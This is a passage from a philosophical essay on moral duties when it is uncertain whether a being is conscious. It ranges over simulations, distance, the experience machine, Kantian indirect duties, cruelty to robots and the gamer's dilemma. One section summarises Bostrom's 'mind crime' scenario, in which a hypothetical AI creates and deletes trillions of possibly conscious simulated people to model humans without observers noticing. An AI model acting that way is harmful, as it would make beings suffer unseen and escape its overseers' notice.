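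The expected value principle gives the two groups equal weight, but other attitudes to risk do not. If you ignore any probability as low as one in a thousand, you will ignore the zombies however many there are, but you still have reason to protect the crowd. If you worry most about the worst outcome, you may be more concerned about the zombies, because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of wronging all of them. The doubt about the zombies is also easier to resolve, since one good argument about moral status would settle it for all of them, whereas you might have to examine the figures in the crowd one by one to find the conscious people.

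Chalmers's doubt is about morality, and averaging over moral views can make the answer depend on the unit of value. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* discusses a case with this structure. Suppose you can save either a human or a pair of creatures that is together equally likely to be worth half as much as the human or twice as much. If you set the human's value at 100, the pair is worth either 50 or 200, which averages 125, so you should save the pair. If you set the pair's value at 100, the human is worth either 200 or 50, which also averages 125, so you should save the human.

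Chalmers measures the moral value of zombies against that of chickens, which is reasonable as long as the value of a chicken is not in doubt. If you are unsure of a fact, such as whether a figure feels pain, you can avoid this problem by measuring all values against a real person's pain.

### Living with one per cent of doubt

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *1% Skepticism*, asks how someone with small but serious doubts about the world should live. He is about 99% confident that things are roughly as they seem. He gives the remaining 1% to all radically sceptical scenarios, such as that he is dreaming, is a brief product of random chance, or lives in a small or unstable simulation. A large, stable simulation doesn't count as radically sceptical, because most of our ordinary beliefs could still be true in it.

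He reaches figures like this by asking what could justify more confidence. For example, he thinks there is a 20% chance that he is wrong about what dreams are generally like, and a 20% chance that, if he is wrong, he often dreams of ordinary scenes like sitting in his office. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance that he often has such dreams, so he finds it hard to see how he could be 99.999% sure he is awake.

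The effect on his conduct is small. While crossing an empty campus after reading about dreams, he put a leap into one of his steps to try to fly. He thought then that there was perhaps a 0.3% chance he was dreaming, and that he would lose almost nothing if he failed.

On another day he couldn't decide whether to weed his garden or read Borges. In his reconstruction, the book was worth 2 immediately and 1 in the long run, while weeding was worth −1 immediately and 4 in the long run, so each totalled 3. He then allowed a 1% chance of a sceptical scenario in which the long-run benefits had only a 50% chance of arriving. That lowered the value of the book to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.98, and he read the book.

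Doubts about other people work in the same way. Suppose Schwitzgebel is only just willing to give up a pleasure of his own to give you a certain pleasure. If his credence that you exist drops to 0.998, he should now be willing to give up only 0.998 as much. He finds this unwelcome, but suggests that his doubts about the future may offset it, because selfish projects, such as a career, often bring their benefits late, while kindness often does good at once. Imagine he can spend an evening on work that will be worth 100 to him in ten years, or on help worth 100 to a friend tonight. If his credence in the future is 0.995 and his credence that the friend exists is 0.998, the work is worth 99.5 and the help 99.8, so his scepticism favours the friend.

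Doubts this small could change a close decision, but they could not excuse cruelty. When p is 0.998, the expected harm of a broken arm falls only from 10,000 to 9,980.

Schwitzgebel still thinks there can be something wrong with expressing the doubt. He once told his dying father, after a conversation about death and God, that there was about a 99.8% chance that his father existed, and he felt that the remark distanced them from each other. He suspects that the problem is a lack of respect. "I have some doubts about whether you exist" singles out the listener, whereas "We might all be in a simulation" puts the speaker and the listener in the same position.

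### Short simulations and the far future

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, starts from much the same possibility as Hanson but uses it to defend helping others now. He challenges the view that, because far more beings could live over the next billions of years than are alive today, almost all the value of our actions lies in their effects over that time.

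Those effects require a long future, and a simulation may not have one. A computer can run many short simulations for the price of a long one, so most of the copies of you who face your current choice may be in simulations that end within decades or centuries. When they work for the far future, they achieve nothing. When they help the people and animals around them, the help is real, and it happens once for every copy. Tomasik estimates the value of far-future work relative to short-term help as

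T × D / (E/N + F)

Here E is the amount of experience on Earth in the near term, and N is the average amount that a civilisation about to colonise space will produce. F is the fraction of that later experience that takes place in detailed simulations of planets at our stage of history. T measures how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which could be very intense. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future.

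Tomasik thinks E/N may be below 10^-30, and he guesses 10,000 for T and one thousandth for D. If there are no simulations, F is zero and the formula makes far-future work at least 10^31 times as valuable as short-term help. If F is one in a million, as he roughly estimates, the ratio falls to ten million. F can't be more than 1, so simulations could make short-term help more valuable only if T or D was also lower. Tomasik accepts that other possible inputs could favour short-term help, and he regards all his figures as very uncertain.

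Hanson and Tomasik agree that people who may be simulated should pay more attention to the present, but they disagree about how much to care about other people because they imagine different simulations. Tomasik counts only those in which most of the people and animals who seem to exist are simulated in some detail. He calls simulations like Hanson's party "solipsish" because they contain so few people, which leaves hardly anyone to help. So the possibility that you are simulated could support feeding hungry strangers today or forgetting about them, depending on whether you think the designers simulated them in detail.

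Doubts about whether simulated people are conscious affect Tomasik's comparison less than one might expect. He would value helping simulated people less in proportion to the doubt, but the same doubt also lowers the value of the far future, because many of the most populous futures contain mostly digital minds.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

The p × H test seems to fail when H has no limit. Suppose a stranger tells you that a pebble contains a simulation of 10^50 people, who will all suffer if you kick it. Even if you think the chance he is right is only one in 10^40, the expected number of victims is ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. A claim like this would outweigh almost every ordinary consideration, and anyone can make one. Philosophers call such cases Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets money by promising an astronomical reward.

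Large numbers cause problems even without tiny probabilities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the view that we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, then on this view they together matter as much as ten trillion humans, and their welfare might be our highest priority. One philosopher is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

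Schwitzgebel gives three reasons for ignoring extremely remote possibilities in his own life. First, they roughly cancel out by symmetry, since for every unlikely god who would reward him for weeding, he can imagine another who would punish him. Similarly, the pebble might contain people who will suffer unless you kick it. Second, he thinks extra rewards may bring diminishing returns, since 10^20 years of bliss may not be 10^20 times as good as one year. Third, he is loss averse and would refuse a gamble that was almost certain to kill him, even if it offered a minute chance of 10^100 lifetimes of pleasure.

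The last two reasons are less convincing when the possible victims are other people. Each added year of life might be worth less than the one before, but the billionth person in the pebble would suffer as much as the first. You may prefer to keep what you have when only your own welfare is at stake, but that preference is harder to defend when somebody else bears the risk.

Tomasik discusses a different reply to Pascal's mugging, proposed by Hanson. The more people someone says you can affect, the less likely it is that you are the one who can affect them. If the probability shrinks in proportion to the number of people, the expected number of victims stays limited however large the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this a leverage penalty, worries that it would require you to reject such a claim whatever the evidence, even if the mugger opened a fiery portal in the sky. Tomasik replies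 that a universe with enough computing power to make the claim true could also contain vast numbers of people who are shown such a portal by muggers who are lying.

None of these replies justifies ignoring an ordinary figure who is probably not real. Hanson's penalty doesn't apply, because being able to hurt the person in front of you is not extraordinary. The appeal to symmetry doesn't work either. As far as you know, kicking the pebble is as likely to help someone as to hurt them, but if a figure screams when you twist its arm, you are much more likely to be hurting it than helping it. Schwitzgebel himself says that decisions at a credence of one in 10^50 are very different from decisions at one in a thousand.

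## What is owed to real patients who are far away or out of sight?

People who live among shadow people may still be able to help or harm someone real, but only someone they cannot see. Philosophers have argued for decades about an everyday version of this situation, in which the people nearby are also real and the only question is whether distance weakens a person's claim to be helped.

### Singer's pond and Unger's envelope

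In November 1971, refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, published the following year, argues that well-off people abroad were wrong to let this happen. It asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. You should obviously wade in, even though it would muddy your clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if you can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, you ought to. The principle sets no limit on distance, so it covers a stranger ten thousand miles away as well as a child ten yards away.

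Singer gives little argument for treating distance as morally irrelevant. He thinks any principle of equality or impartiality forbids us to give people less weight because they are far away, though he grants that we may know better how to help those nearby. In a later restatement, *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1997), he reports that virtually everyone agrees that distance and nationality make no moral difference.

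Singer's argument is weakest where it moves from the child drowning in a pond to a general principle. You should save the child, but that could be because you must rescue anyone in danger in front of you, or because you must act when nobody else can. Neither rule requires you to do anything about a famine abroad, so we need more cases to choose between them and Singer's principle.

Unger (1996) presents a series of such cases in *Living High and Letting Die*. In the Vintage Sedan, you meet a man with a badly cut leg. Driving him to hospital would soak your leather seats in blood and cost you over $5,000, so you leave him and he loses the leg. In the Envelope, you throw away a UNICEF appeal for $100, and over thirty more children die than if you had donated. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the person with the envelope, even though helping would have cost the driver more than fifty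 times as much and saved only a leg.

Unger tests whether distance explains this by changing how far away the victims are. In the Bungalow Compound, you ignore the same UNICEF appeal while on holiday in Haiti, and some of the children it would save are a few feet away, behind a wall. Most people still excuse you. In the CB Radios, the injured man is ten miles off and calls you on the radio, and most people still condemn you for driving the other way. They condemn you even when three richer drivers, all closer to him, hear the same plea and refuse. Unger concludes that our verdicts depend mainly on how conspicuous the need is, which he thinks has no moral weight.

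"Most people" here means students, colleagues and friends whom Unger asked informally, as he admits in a footnote. He hoped that a graduate student would run proper experiments, but nobody volunteered. Even if the sedan and the envelope are morally alike, we could make our verdicts consistent by excusing the driver too. Unger rejects this, but on his own account the harsh verdict also depends on how conspicuous the injured man is. He therefore has to claim that we see what matters more clearly when the need is conspicuous. That is plausible, but the paired cases don't prove it.

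Feldman (1998), in a review also called *Living High and Letting Die*, objects that the last chapter of Unger's book undermines the rest. Unger says there that calling conduct "wrong" means that it falls too far short of whatever standards are in force in the conversation. Ordinary conversations have lenient standards, so on this view people who say it is all right to throw the envelope away are correct. Feldman points out that even a miser can agree that he ought to give more by extremely strict standards.

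### Kamm's case for the near

Frances Kamm thinks that nearness can strengthen a duty to rescue. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* sets out her main pair of cases, which are meant to differ only in distance. In Near Alone, you are visiting a foreign country and you alone see many children drowning in a pond. If you put $500 into a machine, rescue equipment will scoop one of them out. In Far Alone, you alone know that children are drowning in a distant part of the country, and putting $500 into the same kind of machine will save one. Kamm finds the duty stronger in Near Alone, even though the cost, the certainty of success and the number of possible rescuers are the same in both cases.

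Kamm's explanation starts from the idea that morality lets you give your own life more weight than an impartial observer would. On her view, as the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* puts it, what is close "looms larger" from a human being's perspective. Kamm suggests that if you use this permission, you may also acquire a duty to look after what is associated with you, including the area around you. If you may spend Saturday on your garden because it is yours, then perhaps a child who falls into the pond beside it is your responsibility in a way that a distant child is not.

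Kamm presents this only as a possibility, and it isn't clear why the permission should come with that particular duty. Someone whose family, work and friends are all overseas might be associated more closely with strangers there than with strangers in the street outside. Her evidence is also flawed, because her two cases differ in more than distance. In Near Alone you see the children, but in Far Alone you only know about them. The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann put both cases to ordinary people in 2013, and their participants may have felt slightly more obliged in Near Alone. When the researchers kept constant how directly the agent learns of the suffering, distance made no difference.

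*Singer vs Kamm on Distance* points out that this result also undermines a popular argument for Singer's side, that our intuitions must be unreliable because they respond to mere distance. The result does not count against Singer's principle, though, and it fits reasonably well with Unger's suspicion that we respond to how vividly a need strikes us.

In *Fellow Strangers*, Hartford (2021) offers a way to respect both sides by arguing that distance can affect how much blame someone deserves even if it doesn't affect whether the act was wrong. She uses an account on which blame depends on how much concern for others the act expresses. Watching a child drown takes far more indifference than deleting an email, so the two omissions could be equally wrong but not equally blameworthy.

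All of this concerns the duty to help. Kamm (2012) observes in *The new problem of distance in morality* that people don't think the duty not to harm is stronger towards those nearby. For example, nobody thinks you may poison a well more freely if it is in another country. So if a patient is far away or out of sight, that might excuse you from rescuing them, but it doesn't permit you to harm them.

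### When everyone nearby is empty

If everyone near the agent were a shadow person, one bleeding at the roadside would be just as conspicuous as Unger's injured man, and the agent would still know of the real children only through the charity appeal in the envelope. An agent who helps wherever the need is most vivid would ruin her car to help the shadow person and throw the appeal away.

If sentientism is true and the agent knows that the figure near her is an unconscious shadow person, she owes it nothing for its own sake, and Kamm's duty to the near does not apply. Critics of Singer sometimes object that his view would have you leave a drowning child in a pond, keep your suit clean and send the money you saved overseas. Doing this to a real child seems monstrous, but it is the kind thing to do if you know the child is a shadow person.

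Someone whose whole world is a simulation can't send money or supplies to real people outside it. Imagine that Nadia is the only conscious inhabitant of a simulated coastal town. Engineers outside are running the simulation to learn how people react to a flood warning, and they will use the results to protect a real town. Nadia has worked this out. She can help the real townspeople only by affecting what the engineers learn.

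Suppose the engineers want to know how much neighbours normally help one another. If Nadia heroically carries shadow people to safety to make a good impression, the engineers may overestimate how much real neighbours will help and provide too few boats. She would do more for the real town by behaving as she would have if she had never found out. But if the engineers want to know how many people one determined volunteer can evacuate in an hour, she should carry as many shadow people as she can. The same concern for the real townspeople leads her to treat the shadow people differently in the two cases.

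Hanson's party guest also pays attention to whoever is watching, but she does it to stay alive. Nadia might behave identically all evening while acting for strangers. Her position is fragile because it depends on knowing what the engineers want. If she has no idea, a heroic rescue is about as likely to mislead them as to help them, so concern for them gives her little reason to choose either way. Even a small credence that the figures can suffer would then be reason enough to rescue them.

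### The altruist in the experience machine

Unlike Nadia, an altruist in Robert Nozick's experience machine doesn't know that the figures are empty, because the machine makes its users forget that they plugged in. Nozick deliberately kept needy people out of *The Experience Machine* (1974). He stipulates that others can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to serve them. In a 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines.

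A doctor named Grace can either spend thirty years treating malaria in a poor district, with many failures, or float in a tank and seem to cure ten times as many patients. If she chooses the tank, the people she would have treated get no doctor.

If Grace cares about her patients, the tank offers her nothing she wants, because her wish that sick people recover comes true only if they do. Nozick describes a man who is happy because he believes that his partner is faithful and his children love him, when in fact his partner is having secret affairs and his children detest him. The man wants his belief to be true. Similarly, Grace enjoys curing people because she thinks they are better off. If she entered the tank for that enjoyment, she would give up actually helping them.

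Another of Nozick's thought experiments, the result machine, lets us separate her possible motives further. The machine produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. We can suppose that it gives the user no sense of achievement.

| Grace's choice | Are real patients cured? | Does she feel helpful? | Does she do the curing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | No | Yes, constantly | No |
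| Result machine | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary practice | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

If a doctor cares only about feeling helpful, she will choose the experience machine. If she cares only about the patients, she will have no preference between the result machine and ordinary practice when both cure the same number of people, and she will choose the machine if it cures even one more. If she insists on ordinary practice even when the machine would cure twice as many, she cares about being the one who helps. Nozick finds it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. That is a good reason to write your own novel, but a weaker reason to refuse a machine that would save someone from dying of malaria.

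Nozick wants to know whether anything besides experience makes a life good for the person living it. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) suggests that his criticism would have been more effective if the user's behaviour affected other people, but that change would have made it less effective for his purpose. Even someone who thinks that only pleasure has value should refuse to plug in if real patients are waiting outside, because the patients would lose more pleasure than Grace would gain. Her refusal is then evidence that she cares about other people, and it doesn't answer Nozick's question.

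Once Grace is in the tank, she does not know that she is neglecting anyone. If she chose to enter it knowing how that would harm her patients, she failed them by making that choice. If somebody plugged her in while she slept, she has not abandoned anyone. Nozick says there is no fact about whether a person who has been in the tank for years is kind or brave, and he later adds that such a person would not really make choices. This is convincing if the machine scripts her decisions along with everything else. But if it supplies only the patients and leaves her to decide whether to get up at three in the morning for them, the decision seems to be hers.

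### People behind the figures

Some patients are hidden in the agent's immediate surroundings rather than far away. The simplest case is a patient who acts through a figure, such as an avatar in an online game. The avatar feels nothing, but its player does, and what you owe the player depends on which effects of your actions reach her. Shooting the avatar in a game about shooting does her no wrong. But if you insult the avatar, she reads the insult, and if you burn down the castle she spent four hundred hours building, she loses it.

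Some ways of mistreating a program that acts for its owner harm the owner, while others don't. Suppose a pensioner uses a program to sell her furniture online. She will never hear of it if you are rude to the program, but if you trick it into accepting a fake payment, she loses her furniture. Psychologists have run experiments on a similar arrangement, in which a program earns money for people. With a game character, by contrast, rudeness does reach the person playing it. Knowing that the program and the character feel nothing therefore doesn't settle how you may treat them, because you also need to know who bears the loss.

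### One conscious figure in a thousand

Suppose exactly one of a thousand figures on a pier is conscious, and nobody can tell which. If you push one of them into the sea, there is a 99.9% chance that you have hurt no one. If you push in n different figures, the chance that the conscious one is among them is n in a thousand, so it reaches 50% after 500 and 100% after all thousand. In the earlier crowd, each figure had its own independent chance of being conscious, so there was a 37% chance that pushing in all thousand would hurt no one.

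Several people can also divide the pushing among themselves. If a thousand visitors each push in a different figure, together they certainly drown someone, even though each can truthfully say that he almost certainly hurt nobody.

We can still judge such acts one at a time by using the expected value rule. If drowning someone does H units of harm and each push brings a benefit of B, the rule allows a single push only if B is greater than H/1,000. It allows the whole series only if 1,000 × B is greater than H, which is the same condition. The visitors go wrong only if they round a chance of one in a thousand down to zero, because a thousand of them would then ignore a total of one expected death.

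A harder problem remains even if everyone calculates correctly. The broken arm from earlier counted for 10,000 units of harm, and breaking a random figure's arm has an expected harm of 10. Suppose each attempt also brings somebody a treat worth 11. The benefit of each act then exceeds its expected harm, and the whole series brings 11,000 units of benefit against an expected 10,000 of harm. Yet many people think you must not break an innocent person's arm to give a thousand others a small treat, whatever the total. If they are right, the series is wrong, and they have to explain what is wrong with the individual acts, each of which very probably hurts nobody.

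One answer is to judge each act by the policy it belongs to, but every act belongs to many policies. A man who breaks one arm can say that his policy was to do it once in his life. We also can't say that every policy sure to injure someone is wrong, because that would rule out driving. Any one car journey is very unlikely to kill anyone, but all the journeys in a country over a year certainly will. We accept this because driving does a great deal of good, including for most of those at risk, and because we require brakes and speed limits. By contrast, the figures on the pier get nothing from the treats, and nobody has tried to find out which of them is real.

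What the agent learns along the way also matters. If she can tell after each push whether the figure was conscious, and the first 999 were not, she can be certain that the last one is. The first push carried only a remote risk of harming someone, but the last would deliberately harm a known person.

Helping a crowd of mostly unconscious figures takes far more resources than not harming them. If only one of a thousand figures is a real, hungry person, you must hand out a thousand loaves to be sure of feeding that person, while a single loaf sent overseas could feed someone you know is real. If you could test for consciousness, you would need about 500 tests on average to find the right figure, so testing first saves resources if each test uses less than the equivalent of about two loaves. Avoiding harm usually requires no test, because you can refrain from pushing a thousand figures off a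 pier as easily as one.

### Victims inside the agent's own calculations

The most hidden patients would be those inside the agent's own computations. Nick Bostrom discusses this possibility as "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines an extremely capable AI that, to understand human psychology, creates trillions of simulated people detailed enough to be conscious. It puts them through different situations to see how they react, then deletes them when it has nothing more to learn. Outside observers might notice only that the machine had become very good at predicting people.

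When a human imagines a crime, no one is hurt. A novelist can torture a character for three hundred pages because her mental picture of him is far too simple to feel anything. This would stop being true of Bostrom's AI as its imagination improved. A few statistics would probably be enough for it to predict which bread you will buy, but to predict how you would behave after a week as a hostage, it might need a model so detailed that the model suffers. Even an AI trying to check whether a plan would hurt anyone might run such a model, and so hurt the simulated person.

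So a careful agent would need a way to recognise dangerous computations before running them. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes looking for a test that may flag a harmless calculation as a possible person but never clears a calculation that is one. Such a test doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness. The agent only needs to identify some large class of calculations that are definitely not people and do as much of its thinking as possible with those. It must forgo some harmless calculations because the test cannot clear them. People don't yet agree on where that class ends, and someone who thinks unconscious desires are enough for moral status would draw it more narrowly than a sentientist would.

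### The last man

In the 1973 paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, the philosopher Richard Routley imagines a case with no distant or hidden people left to harm. The last man alive after the collapse of the world system sets about destroying every living thing, animal or plant, as far as he can (painlessly, if you like). Routley is arguing against the principle that people may do as they please so long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man seems to satisfy this principle, but Routley thinks he still acts wrongly.

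Most sentientists count animals as patients, so Routley's version still contains some. For a case with no patients, suppose the animals have already died out and the man sets a timer to burn the remaining forests an hour after his death. When the fire starts, nobody is left to feel it, regret it or miss the trees.

If the trees matter for their own sake, they are moral patients and the man wrongs them. A sentientist, who denies that they are patients, can say either that he does nothing wrong, which many people find hard to believe, or that he destroys something valuable without wronging anyone. She faces the same choice about the last conscious inhabitant of a simulation who leaves instructions for its shadow people to be tortured after his death. If he is rightly certain that they feel nothing, then on her view he owes them nothing, and any objection to his instructions has to rest on something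 other than a debt to a victim.

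## Can mistreating someone who feels nothing still be wrong?

Conrad lives in a simulated town where some residents are conscious and others are shadow people. He has read the program that runs his neighbour, Mr Hale, and is rightly certain that Mr Hale feels nothing. Every night Conrad locks Mr Hale in a cellar and stands outside the door, enjoying the sound of him pleading for the key. Nobody else ever finds out, and each morning the program restores Mr Hale to perfect health with no memory of the night.

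If sentientism is true, Conrad owes Mr Hale nothing for Mr Hale's own sake, just as the last man owes nothing to the shadow people in his instructions. Many people will still feel that Conrad is doing something wrong. If they are right, what he does at night could be wrong because of how it affects the real people he meets by day, or because of what it does to his character or shows about it. He could also be wronging Mr Hale, despite what he has read in the program.

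### Kant's old dog

Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong even though he believed we owe animals nothing. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* quotes his claim that a human being has duties only to human beings, because only a person's will can put someone under an obligation. In his lectures on ethics, Kant discusses a man who has his dog shot because it is no longer useful to him. The man breaks no duty to the dog, but he damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs to do his duty to other people.

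We know Kant's lectures from students' notes. According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014), the only passage on the ethics of animals that Kant authorised is section 17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*. There he says that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a natural tendency that helps us treat other people well. He classes the duty to avoid such cruelty as a duty to oneself. Philosophers often call such duties indirect. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) describes a thing as having indirect moral status if you must take account of it only to comply with a duty to something else.

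It matters whether Conrad's duty is ultimately to others or to himself. If every other real person left town, he would have nobody to mistreat by day, but he could still be destroying a part of himself that he ought to preserve. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* treats the duty to oneself as central and connects it to human dignity. Kant makes a similar point about people who wantonly destroy beautiful crystals and plants, so he could also object to the last man's plan to burn the forests.

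The argument seems to extend easily to Mr Hale. Sparrow (2020) explains in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* that the worry about animals depends on a resemblance: an animal in pain moves and sounds somewhat like a human in pain, so ignoring the animal may teach us to ignore the human. Mr Hale sounds exactly like a human in pain, so if ignoring animals has this effect, ignoring him should have it even more strongly.

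Kant thought we must respect humanity as an end in itself, and Korsgaard notes in *Fellow Creatures* that he identified our humanity with our rational nature. A dog feels but, in Kant's view, doesn't reason. An elaborate shadow person might appear to reason, make promises and set itself goals without feeling anything, so a Kantian would have to ask whether it was a person after all. We will assume that Mr Hale is too simple for the question to arise.

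One objection is that the causal claim may be false. Sparrow describes a long dispute about whether enjoying violent or sexist representations changes how people treat each other. Many social psychologists think it obviously does, but many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this and point out that national crime rates show no visible effect. Sparrow concludes that the argument will persuade only people who already accept it. He also notes that roboticists who want robots to teach people rely on the same kind of claim, and that companies would hardly spend so much on advertising if representations never affected behaviour.

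Even if cruelty to shadow people usually makes people crueller, Conrad may be an exception. He might have done this for thirty years and still be a patient father and a generous colleague. If his nights in the cellar made him gentler by day, an argument based only on the effect on others would imply that he should continue. A Kantian could reply that the duty to himself remains, but would then need to explain what Conrad has damaged in himself if his sympathy for real people is intact.

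The other common objection is that Kant gives the wrong reason for not beating a dog. The obvious reason is that it hurts the dog, and any effect on your manners seems secondary. Camenzind traces criticism of Kant's position back to Arthur Schopenhauer and Leonard Nelson, and says that Kant's defenders reply that his view supports a lot of protection for animals in practice. That reply doesn't answer the objection about reasons. But the objection has little force in Conrad's case, because Mr Hale feels no pain. An indirect duty may therefore be the right kind to have about shadow people, even if it seems inadequate for dogs.

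*Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) raises a problem that does apply to Conrad. Kant thinks the analogy between animals and humans is mistaken, so it would be more consistent for him to tell us to stop making it. Similarly, if cruelty to Mr Hale spreads to real people only because Conrad's feelings confuse the two, he could learn to tell them apart. An actor who regularly pretends to strangle a colleague on stage doesn't seem to become more dangerous to her offstage. It is an empirical question whether anyone can keep the two apart so reliably when the figure is as lifelike as Mr Hale and the pleasure comes from his pleading.

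### Cruelty without consequences

Sparrow wants to criticise Conrad without predicting what he will do next. Sparrow begins with a February 2015 video from the robotics company Boston Dynamics, in which a man kicks a four-legged robot called Spot to show that it can keep its balance. The video has had some 20 million views, and many commenters express pity for the robot or call the kick cruel. Not everyone agrees, so Sparrow adds cases that are harder to dismiss. In one, a man becomes more and more enraged as he beats a lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries out. In another, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is always polite to the white one, but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist and wrong, although neither robot can take offence.

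Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, can explain these reactions because it asks what kind of person would act this way. Virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. If only a cruel person would enjoy Mr Hale's pleading, Conrad's enjoyment is enough to make his conduct vicious. The fault is in his character, even though he wrongs neither Mr Hale nor anybody else.

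Sparrow's intuitions were different for kindness. He has no inclination to praise a woman who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it treats and speaks to it gently. He thinks people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but almost never real virtues.

Part of his explanation is that we should be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. There are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, and a community suffers more from overlooking a vice than from overlooking a virtue. We also judge failures differently. A bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but if someone's attempt to help was never likely to work, we start to doubt that she really wanted to help.

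Sparrow also appeals to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the judgment needed to live well, which includes knowing how the world works. Aristotle held that exercising any virtue requires it. A practically wise person would know that a robot dog gains nothing from a walk, so walking it isn't kindness. But a person can be deluded and still be cruel, so cruelty doesn't require practical wisdom.

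On this view, some responses can still be virtuous. A passer-by who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, which the robot represents. Someone who reasonably mistakes a machine for a living thing may also act virtuously. This would include the police officer in Keene who broke a car window to save a doll. Sparrow says only that such a person "might" be acting virtuously, because one could hold that practical wisdom depends on the facts rather than on what the agent could have known.

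The comparison with attempted murder doesn't fit Conrad well. A would-be murderer who stabs a pile of pillows thinks somebody is under the blanket. Conrad has no such belief, and he isn't trying to hurt anyone. Sparrow's remark about wincing is a better basis for criticising him. If a wince at a robot dog can be about real dogs, then pleasure in Mr Hale's pleading can be about real people. Such pleasure would make Conrad cruel even though he knows exactly what Mr Hale is. But if he stood at the cellar door because he admired the programmers' work on the voice, he would be peculiar but not obviously cruel.

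Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, challenges the asymmetry in several ways. Even if people condemn vice more readily than they praise virtue, he says, perhaps they ought to praise virtue more. He also argues that someone who deliberately does wrong has to know what would do harm and why it is wrong, so if ignorance is a barrier to virtue, it should also be a barrier to vice.

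His most persuasive objection concerns practice. Pilots acquire real skills in flight simulators, and many virtue ethicists think that virtues are like skills. Suppose Conrad's sister Rosa knows that Mr Hale feels nothing, but spends an hour each week listening patiently to his complaints because she wants to be more patient with her father. Sparrow never denies that practice works, so he can accept that Rosa may become kinder. He denies only that she is being kind to Mr Hale during that hour. That seems right, but her effort to improve still reflects well on her, so Sparrow's claim that behaviour towards robots cannot show real virtue looks too strong.

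Coeckelbergh also objects that Sparrow brings back a question virtue ethics was supposed to avoid, which is what the robot is like inside. On Sparrow's view, we can condemn cruelty to a robot without asking whether it feels, but we have to ask before we praise kindness to it. Sparrow can reasonably reply that helping someone aims at making them better off, so it matters whether they can be better off. *Sympathy for Dolores* tries to avoid the question by separating moral consideration from rights. It denies that robots have rights or dignity, but holds that we must give them another kind of consideration because how we treat them can make us better or worse people.

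### The gamer's dilemma

People kill computer characters who beg for mercy, and few players think this makes them cruel. The usual defence is that nobody gets hurt. Luck (2009) observes in *The gamer's dilemma* that the same defence would justify virtual child abuse, which many players who commit virtual murder without hesitation find deeply disturbing. Unless there is a morally relevant difference between the two, either both are permissible or both are wrong.

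In *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2014), John Danaher reviews the five possible differences between virtual killing and virtual abuse that Luck considers. The simplest is that society accepts virtual killing but not virtual abuse. Danaher thinks Luck is right to dismiss this quickly, and societies have accepted many things that were wrong. Another is that virtual abuse is more likely to lead to real abuse, which raises the same disputes as Kant's causal claim. A third is that people who play violent games enjoy winning, whereas anyone who chose to play a game about abuse would have to enjoy the act. But some players enjoy the killing for its own sake, and awarding points for virtual abuse would hardly make it acceptable.

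Christopher Bartel distinguishes the two acts by what they produce. According to IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma*, he proposes that virtual child abuse, unlike virtual murder, is an instance of child pornography. If such material is wrong even when no child took part in making it, this explains why players react so differently to the two acts. A defender must still explain why the material is wrong in that case. If it is wrong because it harms real people in a society where it circulates, the proposal doesn't apply to Conrad, whose nights leave no images behind.

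Other philosophers doubt that all acts of the same kind deserve the same verdict. In *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma* (2015), Ali argues that some virtual murders are wrong and some depictions of abuse are permissible, depending on the context in which the game presents them. For example, a story might include abuse to help its audience understand the damage, while a game that offers murder purely as a pleasure might deserve the condemnation that players usually reserve for depictions of abuse. In *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma* (2020), Ramirez distinguishes a simulation's surface content from its form, which affects how far the player experiences the events as though they were really happening. He thinks the serious moral concern is with simulations that produce these "virtually real" experiences, whichever act they depict.

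Both answers weaken the comparison between Conrad and an ordinary player. A chess player captures a bishop as part of a contest, and a player who shoots a guard in an adventure game is usually trying to reach the next room. The guard also looks like a character in a game. Conrad isn't trying to win anything, no story gives the pleading a purpose, and nothing he sees or hears distinguishes Mr Hale from a real man. So someone can consistently think that shooting the guard is harmless fun and that Conrad's nights are vile.

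In *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022), Montefiore and Formosa suggest that part of our reaction isn't moral. Once we set aside the games in which virtual murder also seems wrong, they think non-moral standards better explain the remaining difference in intuition. We apply such standards when we call something creepy or in terrible taste without thinking that it wrongs anybody. This is a serious alternative to every account that finds Conrad blameworthy, since he may revolt us without having done anything wrong. But revulsion alone would not explain why we might hesitate to leave him in charge of someone vulnerable.

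### Could Conrad really know?

All of this assumes that Conrad has good grounds for his certainty. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher argues that Conrad could not have them. Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot consistently behaves at least roughly like a being that we agree has moral status, we should give it the same status.

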